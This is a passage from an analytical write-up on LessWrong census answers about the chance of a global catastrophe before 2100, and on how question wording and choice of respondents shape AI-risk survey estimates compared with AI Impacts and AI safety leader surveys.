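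Respondents' estimates varied so much that no single figure summarizes them well. A quarter of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at about 12% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more. The standard deviation was 31.7 points, compared with about 29 if people had picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random. Involvement in the offline community didn't explain the disagreement, since the correlation between attending meetups and respondents' estimates was 0.001.

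### The corrected question

In the 2023 results, Screwtape wrote that this was one of the questions he most wanted to repeat unchanged, though he found it unfortunate that the heading contradicted the question. In 2024 he reworded it to ask for the probability that humanity "will NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of that size. This version is labeled "fixed" in the results.

The answers now matched the heading, but the sentence was harder to read. One respondent asked whether its two negations could be removed, and suggested asking for the probability of a global catastrophe before 2100.

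The new version makes it possible to estimate how many people had misread the old one. Suppose someone in 2022 thought catastrophe 30% likely, looked only at the heading and wrote 30. The conversion would then wrongly record that person as expecting catastrophe with 70% probability. If the true mean is *c* and a fraction *m* of respondents made this mistake, the converted mean would be:

(1 − *m*)*c* + *m*(100 − *c*) = *c* + *m*(100 − 2*c*)

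If beliefs were the same in 2022 and 2024 and nobody misread the 2024 question, *c* is 38.7 and the converted mean for 2022 should be 22.6 × *m* points higher. It was 2.1 points higher, which would make *m* about 9%.

The estimate is very imprecise. The two means have standard errors of about 2.5 and 2.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 8.4 points. That range is consistent with anything from no misreading to misreading by 37% of respondents.

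The medians suggest that the share of respondents who misread the question is toward the low end. In 2024 about half the answers were 30% or lower, and no more than a quarter were 70% or higher. If views were similar in 2022 and a third of respondents had misread the question, only about 42% of the converted answers would have been 30% or lower, but at least half were.

Mistakes with percentages may also explain part of the gap. At least two people in 2022 seem to have written probabilities as decimals, using 0.6 to mean 60%. Read literally, 0.6 is a 0.6% chance of survival, or a 99.4% chance of catastrophe. In 2024, four people gave 0.5 as the chance that a fair coin comes up heads, and the same mistake would have lowered that year's catastrophe figure. If nobody corrected these answers, they could account for about 1.4 of the 2.1 points, which would leave little of the gap for misreading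 to explain.

This comparison can't detect misreading that was equally common in both versions of the question. But if 10% of respondents had got the 2024 question backwards, the true mean that year would have been about 36% instead of 38.7%, so the converted 2022 figures are good enough for most purposes.

Screwtape expected the answers to fall slowly over the decades, since each year that passes leaves less time for a catastrophe before 2100. The expected change between censuses is tiny. A 30% risk spread evenly over 77 years is about 0.46% a year, so after one year without a catastrophe the remaining risk is still 29.7%. The 2024 mean has a margin of error of about four points, and the risk would take more than a decade to fall by that much.

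### Why this is not p(doom)

A respondent's answer to this question could be higher or lower than their p(doom). Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of killing nearly everyone, and engineered pandemics and nuclear war a combined 25%, would answer 30%, and so would someone who gives AI a 30% chance and worries about nothing else.

A respondent's answer could also be far below their p(doom), because many people who worry about AI include in p(doom) futures where humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. If AI systems took over every government but left eight billion people alive, the census would count that as reaching 2100 safely. It would also exclude extinction after 2100, though this matters less for the many respondents who expected the Singularity by 2060.

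A reader of the 2012 results raised a related objection, that Alexander's survey called these events existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, uses it for events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The reader pointed out that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 95% of people and still settle the galaxy. The heading later changed from "P(xrisk)" to "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which fits the question's wording better.

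In 2022, respondents' median probability for a catastrophe from any cause killing more than 90% of people before 2100 was 30%. An AI catastrophe of that size can't be likelier than one from any cause, so if respondents were consistent, their median for AI alone was at most 30%. It could have been anywhere below that.

### Which disaster seemed likeliest

Alexander's surveys came closer to separating out AI, because they also asked which disaster was the most likely. The 2012 answers were:

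| Disaster | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 23% |
| Environmental collapse | 14.5% |
| Unfriendly AI | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.1% |
| Economic or political collapse | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 3.6% |

"Unfriendly AI" was the community's name for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. In 2011, 16.5% of respondents had chosen it. One reader thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the problem, given that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. Another reader was surprised that almost a third of respondents in 2012 had chosen either kind of pandemic, and wondered whether the community was discussing the wrong risks.

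Each share is the percentage of respondents who chose that catastrophe as the most likely, not the probability they gave it. Someone who thought an engineered pandemic was 10% likely and an AI disaster 9% likely would choose the pandemic, and the table would not record the 9%. The 13.5% for AI is therefore not AI's share of the total risk.

The choice of disaster also depends on how many deaths count. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, collected guesses from participants at an Oxford conference about disasters before 2100. The median answers included these:

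| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |

AI was the least likely of the four risks to kill a billion people, but it tied for first as a cause of extinction. The participants thought a pandemic or nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. The census threshold of 90% lies between the two columns. Some of the census respondents who chose pandemics in 2012 might well have chosen AI if the question had been about extinction.

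The published results for 2022 contain no question about the most likely disaster, so the census can't show how much of the 30% was about AI. The old shares are no substitute, because far more of the 2022 respondents worked in AI and AI had advanced for a decade since then.

### Surveys that asked about AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has put the question to machine learning researchers. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds on LessWrong. The 2022 round drew 738 responses from people who had recently published at two leading conferences. AI Impacts asked them to suppose that human-level AI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5% in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778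 people responded.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a much higher figure from AI safety specialists. The answers were collected in February 2026 from 59 people attending an event on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
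| 2022 census | LessWrong readers | More than 90% of people killed before 2100, from any cause | 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Machine learning researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if human-level AI is built | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | People at an event on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The two figures don't show that LessWrong's readers were slightly more worried than the AI safety leaders, because the two groups answered different questions. The leaders' question counted disempowerment without mass death, which the census left out, while the census counted disasters that kill 95% of people, even if the survivors could rebuild. AI also progressed for three years between the two sets of answers.

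The wording of a question can by itself make a large difference to people's estimates. In 2022 AI Impacts asked separate, randomly chosen groups of its respondents different questions about the risk from AI. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and its median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, although the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely.

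The gap between the researchers' 5% and the leaders' 25% is mostly due to who answered. The first of those two AI Impacts questions was about almost the same event as the leaders' question, and the leaders' deadline of 2100 should, if anything, have lowered their figure. The summary of their results doesn't specify a cause, so their 25% may include some non-AI risk, but AI safety specialists were probably not thinking mainly of pandemics or nuclear war.

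People who attend an event on existential risk are likely to take the danger seriously already, and attending may also have influenced their answers. One of the people who ran the survey acknowledged such an effect but doubted it was large, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the event's memos or seeing its full agenda. The same person stressed how widely the leaders' views differed.

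It is harder to say how much of the gap between the census and the AI Impacts surveys comes from wording. The census question covered every cause and didn't require extinction, which should both raise its figure. LessWrong's readers were probably also more worried about AI than the average researcher, since AI risk has long been a topic on the forum, but the census can't show by how much.

The surveys differ in the same way on when AI will arrive. In 2022, the AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In 2023, they gave the same chance for 2047. Researchers who were asked instead about automating every occupation gave much later dates, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, though the two events are nearly the same.

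For the AI safety leaders, AGI meant AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which is close to the definition about occupations. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% of them thought it at least 50% likely by 2035. The remaining tenth of jobs might be the hardest to automate, and the leaders answered more than two years after the second group of researchers. Neither difference seems large enough to explain most of a gap of more than 80 years, so here too the choice of respondents probably mattered more than the wording.
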